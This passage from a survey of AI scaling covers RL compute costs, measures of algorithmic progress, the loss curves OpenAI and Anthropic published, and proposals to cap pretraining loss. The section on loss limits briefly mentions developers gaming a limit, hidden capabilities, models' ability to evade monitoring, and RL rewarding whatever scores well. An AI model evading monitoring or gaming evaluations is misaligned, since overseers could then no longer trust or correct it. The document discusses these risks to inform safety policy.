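Scaling up RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because RL started so small. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal amounts in July 2025. By Ord's estimate, RL compute had grown about a millionfold by then or soon after, while total training compute had at most doubled. A second millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by up to about 500,000. In the first version of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, Ord expected one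 more tenfold increase in RL that would add little to the total, and in the November version he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold one.

Epoch AI had identified the same limit earlier in 2025. RL compute could grow tenfold every few months only while it was a small part of total training compute. After that, its growth would have to slow to match the total's, about fourfold a year. Ord argues that this leaves answer-time compute, a cost that recurs with every question, as the main way to keep scaling.

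### Replies to Ord

Ord claims that 100 times the training is worth 1,000 times the answer-time compute, citing Jones and an estimate from Epoch AI. The 1,000 looks too high, because Jones's own exchange rate gives 225. With that figure, the rest of Ord's calculation implies that a GPT-sized step would require about 50,000 times the RL compute instead of a million times, which is still far too much to repeat often.

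A commenter on the forum version, *How well does RL scale*, pointed out that a constant inefficiency wouldn't explain RL's shallower slope. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic axis but have the same slope. For the slope to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on. Ord agreed, and suggested that longer answers could be part of the cause. In DeepSeek's R1, answer length grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so total compute grew with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then gives only ten times as many steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope.

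Under that explanation, there is room for improvement because developers can limit the length of answers. The commenter also expected developers to spend more on good training problems as RL compute became expensive, which would reduce overfitting. He guessed that matching the effect of 100 times the pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) expresses doubt that a few points on unnumbered axes can support the 10,000-fold figure. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of an older standard method, although it was tested at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost, and laboratories have probably improved their methods since, largely through better and more varied tasks.

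Epoch AI agrees with Ord that new abilities often require long, expensive answers at first, but expects the cost to fall quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

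Another commenter replied that Ord's exchange rate leaves out the main purpose of RL, which is to raise the level of performance at which further thinking stops helping. The commenter argued that there are some tasks the older model cannot do, however long it writes. Ord answered that RL raises this level largely by making longer answers useful, so the user still pays for them.

Stronger base models may matter most, since Scout's higher ceiling and the link between pretraining loss and later RL scores both suggest that better pretraining makes RL more productive. Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, but by Cotra and Denain's calculation OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. His cost arithmetic still applies to a lab that keeps adding RL to the same base model with the same recipe, but it is much less useful for predicting progress when the base model, tasks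 and recipe all improve together. Leading models have kept improving quickly in the year since he wrote.

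## Studies that separate better methods from added compute

Laboratories change how they train models with each generation, so part of each generation's improvement comes from better methods rather than more compute. The argument for steady progress also depends on methods continuing to improve, so researchers have tried to measure how much they contribute and whether that contribution grows at a regular rate.

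### Effective compute

If a new recipe reaches the old one's loss with a third of the operations, it is three times as efficient. A laboratory that adopts it and also uses four times as much compute as before has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute, because the old recipe would have needed 12 times the operations to reach the same loss. By the GPT-3 formula, the 12-fold increase lowers the loss by about 11%, while the fourfold increase in compute alone would lower it by about 6%.

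The multiplication assumes that the new recipe is three times as efficient at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, such a recipe shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope.

Researchers can measure compute fairly easily, but they can't measure the contribution of better methods directly, so most infer it from the improvement that remains after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technical progress, as the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. This remainder also includes anything the researchers failed to measure, such as better training data.

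### The early estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They trained each network until the correct label was among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. That network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations.

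That figure depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and counting only those 62 would have cut the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The rate also varied by task. In machine translation, the compute needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold in three years.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated effective compute for the largest experiments. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and image recognition had become 25 times as efficient, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They thought 25 was probably too low, because it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet's performance possible.

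*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate for text. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and added the calendar year to the 2022 loss formula, so that each parameter and token counted for more as time passed. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.4 times). When they pooled their ten best versions of the formula, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, and the faster end is a gain of 256 times a year.

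Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times. Later writers often quote this extrapolation, but Ho and colleagues warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain that large. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it contributed more to effective compute than better methods did.

The evidence is hard to interpret because newer models generally had both better methods and more compute. The formula also treats all laboratories as equally skilled in a given year. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

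### Why later estimates disagree

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar halving times of eight months from the 2024 study, six months from a guess by Amodei, and seven and a half months from an analysis of falling prices. Other recent estimates are much further apart.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score estimated from 38 benchmarks. To work out how much of the rise in scores came from compute, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all made by Meta. They estimated that methods improved fivefold a year using the original Llama models, fourfold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 estimate was higher because compute raised scores more slowly in that family, so more of the overall improvement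 was attributed to better methods. The average slope of score against compute gave sixfold a year, and the intervals for the three families ran from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability, and estimates that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found an efficiency gain of only about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed.

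These studies measure different things. A small model can catch up with a larger one using little compute by learning from its output, and researchers usually count only the small model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Such a saving reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it may not help anyone build a model more capable than the teacher. Ho's best guess is that training efficiency, including later stages of training, improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

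### Methods whose value depends on scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives mixture-of-experts, a design that divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token, as an example where this assumption fails. In Davidson's hypothetical numbers, the design is equivalent to having 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. If this multiplier grows by a constant percentage between those points, it rises by about 29% with each tenfold increase in compute.

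| Training compute (operations) | Efficiency compared with the older design |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.4 times |
| 10²² | 1.8 times |
| 10²³ | 2.4 times |
| 10²⁴ | 3.1 times |
| 10²⁵ | 4.0 times |

Suppose a laboratory adopts this method at 10²⁰ operations and then increases its compute tenfold every year. Its efficiency relative to the older design appears to improve by 29% a year for five years, even though its method hasn't changed. A laboratory that stays at 10²⁰ operations gains 10% once.

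The advantage of a real method can grow or shrink with scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) also found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute, and predicted that it could exceed a factor of 7 at 10²² operations. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) found that the advantage of some new optimisers over the usual one shrinks as models get larger. The best were 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

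An improvement can even become harmful as compute grows. Developers normally filter web text heavily before training, and one well-known filter keeps only about 2% of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on a sample of 670 million unfiltered tokens and on five filtered versions of that sample. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but models of 330 million parameters or more did best on it when given enough compute, because filtering had also removed text they could learn from. After repeating the comparison on larger samples, Mohri and colleagues predicted that training on a full collection of 240 trillion tokens might work better without filtering at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 26,000 times the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, so filtering may remain worthwhile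 for a long time.

### Accounting for the 22,000

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt to trace past gains to particular inventions. They swapped the components of a small modern Transformer for older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard network design for text before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100 times, far short of 22,000 times.

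Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The curves for the modern Transformer and a version with 2017-style components had nearly the same slope, which fits Hestness and colleagues' finding that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper. But the LSTM's curve was shallower than either. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5.

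They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The table below shows the results. The last column gives each change's share of the total on a logarithmic scale, so that gains that multiply can be added.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
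| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360 times** | **100%** |

The second row is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues'. Its value also grows with scale, because the older advice became less accurate as compute increased. Changes whose value depends on scale therefore account for 88% of the total. The 22,000 figure is about 6.5 times this total, and better data or inventions the team didn't cover might explain the difference.

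The Transformer's estimated share of the gains depends heavily on the assumption about slopes. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues gave Transformers and older designs the same slope and modeled other gains as a function of time. They estimated the Transformer's advantage at 6.6 times for 10²² operations, compared with 352 times here.

The figure of 352 depends on extrapolating the LSTM curve about a hundred-thousandfold, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size also rested on an almost perfectly straight line, and that advice failed at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues say that better tuning at every size might narrow the gap between the two designs, and that small errors in the LSTM's slope could change their multipliers. We can therefore be more confident that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than about how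 large it was in 2023.

### Measuring progress from different starting points

If a method's value depends on scale, its measured rate of improvement depends on the scale and baseline researchers choose. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers if mixture-of-experts always saves half the compute.

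Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a similar comparison from an earlier version of the same study, which covered 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold when training compute grew as it did historically, but 155-fold when compute was fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Fixing compute lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Replacing the LSTM still accounted for nearly all of the 155-fold gain.

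Davidson thinks that laboratories' own estimates suffer much less from this problem, because they probably compare each new recipe with a recent one. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be 3.3 times. If the company instead tests the 2026 recipe with 10²⁵ operations, it might find that the result matches what the 2025 recipe would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The first figure is only modestly inflated because compute has only tripled between the two models. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish both figures.

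### Better data or better models

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued from experience that a large part of the gain called "algorithmic" comes from better training text rather than new network designs. The studies by Ho and colleagues can't test this, because a better dataset and a better way of learning from the same dataset have the same effect in their formulas.

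Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of model recipes and training data by experiment. They took published model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and public collections of training text from the same period. They then trained models using recipes from some years and data from others, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever training data resembled it most.

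At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were largely independent, since adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two factors multiply, the total gain is about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a higher rate of 2.7 times a year, but the two studies cover different periods and use different measures.

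Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that experiments on small models don't measure. The benefit of better data may also shrink with scale, since a large model can absorb poor text that would take up too much of a small model's capacity, as Mohri and colleagues found. The choice of score may also make better data look more important, because some of the newer collections were filtered by programs trained to recognise text that improves a model's performance.

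Epoch AI's analyses are consistent with both explanations. Its 2025 *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had already distinguished methods that need scale from methods that don't, and estimated the Transformer's efficiency gain at 10 to 50 times in large runs. In the 2026 article, Ho points out that efficiency growth of 10 times a year would imply a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are not very different. Better data and the growing advantage of a few older inventions could each explain part of this. Ho adds that capabilities had recently risen without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale.

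### Extending the trend

Anyone with the same recipe and enough hardware can check a loss curve by repeating the training runs. Past improvement in recipes, by contrast, depended on how many people were looking for improvements, how much they could spend and what they happened to find.

Hernandez and Brown noted that private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought this rise had probably been important in keeping efficiency growing at the same rate. They cited research on computer chips, where sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. On that evidence, keeping efficiency growing at a steady rate may require steadily more effort.

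Finding better methods may also require growing compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute contributes to the discovery of better methods, so a slowdown in compute growth would slow that discovery too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too.

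Luck matters because the gains are so uneven. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a single invention supplied most of the progress they could account for, and no trend can predict when the next one will come. In 2024, Ho and colleagues looked for changes in the rate of progress over time. The only pronounced difference they found was between the years before and after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, though they cautioned that their data were too sparse to detect smaller changes.

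Progress in methods need not slow. Forethought points out that larger training runs may reveal useful methods that nobody could have recognised at a smaller scale, so the past rate could underestimate future progress as well as overestimate it. AI systems now do some of this research, and Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026. But the uncertainty compounds quickly. Three more years of progress would make training 8 times as efficient at the low end of Ho's range and 125,000 times as efficient at the high end.

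## The loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Most studies of better methods are done outside the laboratories, using benchmark scores and rough estimates of compute to infer progress. The laboratories have long measured the loss of each new model but rarely disclosed it. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published Anthropic's in response. These are the first public histories of loss across a leading laboratory's successive models. Both plot loss against date, so compute, data and training recipe can all change from one point to the next.

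### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The chart covers 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with RL.

| Point on the curve | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
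|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Level at which major mathematical results appeared | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

The last column shows the probability a model would have to assign to every correct token to get that row's loss. Small differences in loss compound over a passage. Over 100 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 typically assigns the actual text about 3 million times as high a probability as a model with a loss of 0.91. Some of that gain may come from guessing variable names and formatting better, rather than from understanding the program better.

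The curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although the products improved greatly. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and o3's was 0.902. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Its loss was lower, but the models that followed it went back to a higher loss. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, as thezvi notes.

OpenAI's researchers may have kept finding better pretraining methods during the flat stretch. A lab can use a gain in efficiency to reach a lower loss, or to reach the same loss with a smaller model that costs less to run. Telling which happened would require knowing the compute used for each point, and Raschka wishes OpenAI had drawn the same chart against training operations.

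### How sharply the curve bent

Two days after OpenAI's publication, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham analysed the record for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. They left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, whose date they estimated from the data. Up to February 2026 loss fell by 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

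Loss takes about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. Almost any forecast from this chart therefore depends on which rate the forecaster expects to continue.

The old rate of 0.022 a year averages a sharp drop and a plateau, so it doesn't describe any particular year well. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a few months apart, and then hardly changed. Part of the recent fall also only returned loss to an earlier level, since GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. If one counts only models that set a new low, loss fell by about 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.08 a year from GPT-4.5 to the unreleased model. On this count, the recent rate is 1.6 times the earlier one instead of seven times.

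| Assumed rate | Fall in loss per year | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.732 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fit before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Straight line from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model | 0.065 | 11 months | 10 months |
| METR's fit since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 4 months |

The middle row is a simple average over the four years of the record, included because nobody knows whether the plateau or the steep fall is the better guide. A comparison with earlier models might help. A fall of 0.156 a year from a loss of about 0.9 is roughly a sixth a year. GPT-3 came about fifteen months after GPT-2 and its loss was about a quarter lower, although OpenAI measured the two on different text. The proportional pace of 2026 may therefore be closer to a return to that of 2020 than to something new.

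### Explanations for the bend

The explanation with the largest consequences is that AI systems have started to improve pretraining themselves, but the timing fits it poorly. OpenAI credits its coding agent, Codex, with a part in recent pretraining insights, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports OpenAI's figures for research tasks that take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of them unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October. If agents helped build a model released near the February break, they were earlier and presumably weaker ones.

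OpenAI's data on its researchers raise another doubt. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) notes that the researchers' token use had risen about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Better-chosen experiments could still speed up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the same question and found that much of the evidence allowed several interpretations.

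*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used a backlog of computing power for one or more larger runs. Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, and outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, so there was time for a larger run between them. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

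A rough calculation supports gw. By the GPT-3 formula, lowering loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 34 times the effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 34-fold is about a year and a half of growth, which two delayed years would more than cover. (OpenAI fitted that formula to other text, and it has no irreducible loss. With a floor, the same fall would take more compute.)

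The Chinese outlet 机器之心 points out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased Anthropic model from November also had a much lower loss than its predecessors. A delay at OpenAI can't explain that drop, but this is only one model, and Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the sudden change. The next two or three models from OpenAI will be better evidence than anything in the current chart, because a backlog runs out, whereas AI-assisted research should keep loss falling fast or make it fall faster.

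The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement, a worry Toby Ord has raised about the shape of OpenAI's curve. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The small size matters less when comparing models, because all of them are tested on the same passages and a hard passage raises every model's loss. The more serious risk is that the passages are unrepresentative. Raschka mentions adjusting the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous ways to improve pretraining. A laboratory that raised this share would lower its loss on code, perhaps with no gain on anything else. OpenAI could test for this by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose and scientific papers.

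OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.958 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of nearly 6%, while the chart shows less than 1%. An uncorrected change would make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem, because the number of characters doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

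None of these measurement problems seems large enough to explain the whole fall from about 0.90 to 0.73. But they make the factor of seven less certain, and METR's fit estimates two slopes, a starting level and the date of the break from only about a dozen points.

### Abilities attached to losses

Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's loss with the fluent conversation of the first ChatGPT, losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and a loss of about 0.76 with models beginning to resolve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68.

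All but the last of these are descriptions after the fact, and Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted these abilities applies to OpenAI as much as to anyone. The expectation for the drop from 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast, but it names no particular ability, so it would be hard to say afterwards that it had failed.

The association is also confounded. The models that solved open problems had lower loss than GPT-4, but they had also been through far more RL and could use far more compute on each answer. A chart of loss can't show how much each difference contributed, because according to Pachocki, a chain of reasoning does not reduce the loss a model achieves. If a model with a loss of 0.90 had received the same later training, it might have solved some of the same problems or none of them. OpenAI has not published that comparison.

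*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 nine times out of ten and 0.001 the tenth time, while another always gives the correct token 0.45 and some wrong token 0.5. The first model has a loss of 1.15, and its top guess is right 90% of the time. The second has a loss of only 0.80, but its top guess is never right. Real models are much less extreme, but if two models' losses differ by 0.02, either could be the more accurate.

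### Anthropic's curve and models with equal loss

Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), gives Anthropic's losses back to the first Claude model of 2023. Loss falls over time, as at OpenAI. The chart ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. On AECI, Anthropic's single score for capability across many benchmarks, the November model also scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released.

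Anthropic measures loss on its own codebase, so the two charts don't show which laboratory has the better base model. Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. Even that comparison is rough, because texts differ in how hard they are to predict and in their irreducible loss, so the same improvement in a model can lower the loss by different amounts on different text.

Kaplan's comparison of loss with capability is more useful for the general argument. OpenAI's published losses and the AECI scores for the same models allow a direct check of how closely the two are related.

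| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points below o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, a smaller spread.

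*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 came from RL. Some of it must also come from answer-time compute, because o3 writes out long reasoning and GPT-4o does not. The table can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show that pretraining had stopped mattering. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss only 0.028 lower. If later training was similar for those two models, pretraining was still adding a good deal of capability, and a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might have scored higher than o3.

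Kaplan therefore calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it does not measure the finished product. This agrees with the controlled studies, in which pretraining loss predicted the score after a given amount of RL. To say much about what a new model can do, an outsider who knows its loss would also need to know how much RL its developer did, and how well.

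### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the record to propose that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. He thinks that AI may greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027, and that methods for understanding and monitoring models may not keep up. Publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki judged this worthwhile for the sake of shared safety measures.

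A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute, which is that it would account for better methods as well as added compute. Better methods let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, so a fixed compute limit allows stronger models every year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, which is less than three times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, would have allowed most of them, including some that advanced the frontier.

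Kaplan, who shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, sees three drawbacks.

- Loss misses whatever RL adds, which for o3 was most of the difference from GPT-4o.
- A developer can move the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push developers to put more effort into RL, which may be the more dangerous path.

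The last point is an objection to the effect of a limit, not to the accuracy of the measure. RL has its own alignment problems, since it rewards whatever scores well, so even a perfectly measured limit on loss could leave the world with models that are no weaker but harder to trust. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and offers to share data with OpenAI and others. The proposal also includes outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, and that each company would therefore score itself on code nobody else can see.

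The fullest analysis so far comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

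Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately crude example of gaming, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss on any text with a Z in it is infinite and therefore above every limit. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler versions might pass. A developer might train on data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to undo, or use a training objective other than predicting the next token, and it could be unclear whether this counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors who can read the training code and datasets, and who can train a suspect model a little further to uncover hidden capabilities.

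Their larger worry is what they call an overhang, a stock of unused discoveries that builds up because a limit on loss doesn't stop researchers from finding better training methods. Someone could leak or steal these discoveries, and if the limit ended, a developer could apply them all at once and return to near the old trend. If gw is right about OpenAI, the curve already contains an example, in which two years of unapplied research produced a sudden fall in loss. Larsen and colleagues answer that nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates an overhang, and that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They would prefer a limit that also restrained work on pretraining methods.

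Pachocki himself had named four difficulties. Losses are hard to compare between laboratories, they are not tied to tests that could guide decisions, they don't measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared test set. They aren't much troubled by not knowing the lowest possible loss either, because they favour slowing down now whatever its value.

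The irreducible loss, or floor, matters more for anyone who wants to set a series of limits in advance. Suppose the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.60. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would then achieve about 24% of the remaining possible improvement. If the floor is 0.30, the same step would achieve only about 7%. Equal reductions in loss may therefore represent very different shares of what a model has left to learn, and fitted loss curves give poor estimates of the floor.

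How much a limit on loss would slow AI depends most on how much RL can improve a fixed base model. If Ord is right that further RL on the same base model soon becomes too expensive, a limit on pretraining would also greatly limit what RL can achieve. Larsen and colleagues, however, find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without exceeding the limit.

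## Capability trends on benchmarks and in real work

Loss doesn't capture the gains from RL and longer answers, so tracking finished models over the years requires testing what they can do. But Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks on one scale, and METR's time horizon does so by rating each task according to how long it takes a person.

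### One scale from 41 benchmarks

The ECI borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as a point on an S-curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. A fitting program searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once.

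Models that took several benchmarks let us compare models that took different ones. Suppose two tests both have s = 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, a new model scores 50% on the hard test, and neither took the other's test. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Its capability is therefore 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's. The tests differ by 4 units in difficulty, so the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one. Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks this way. In the paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues fitted the scores without using release dates or compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

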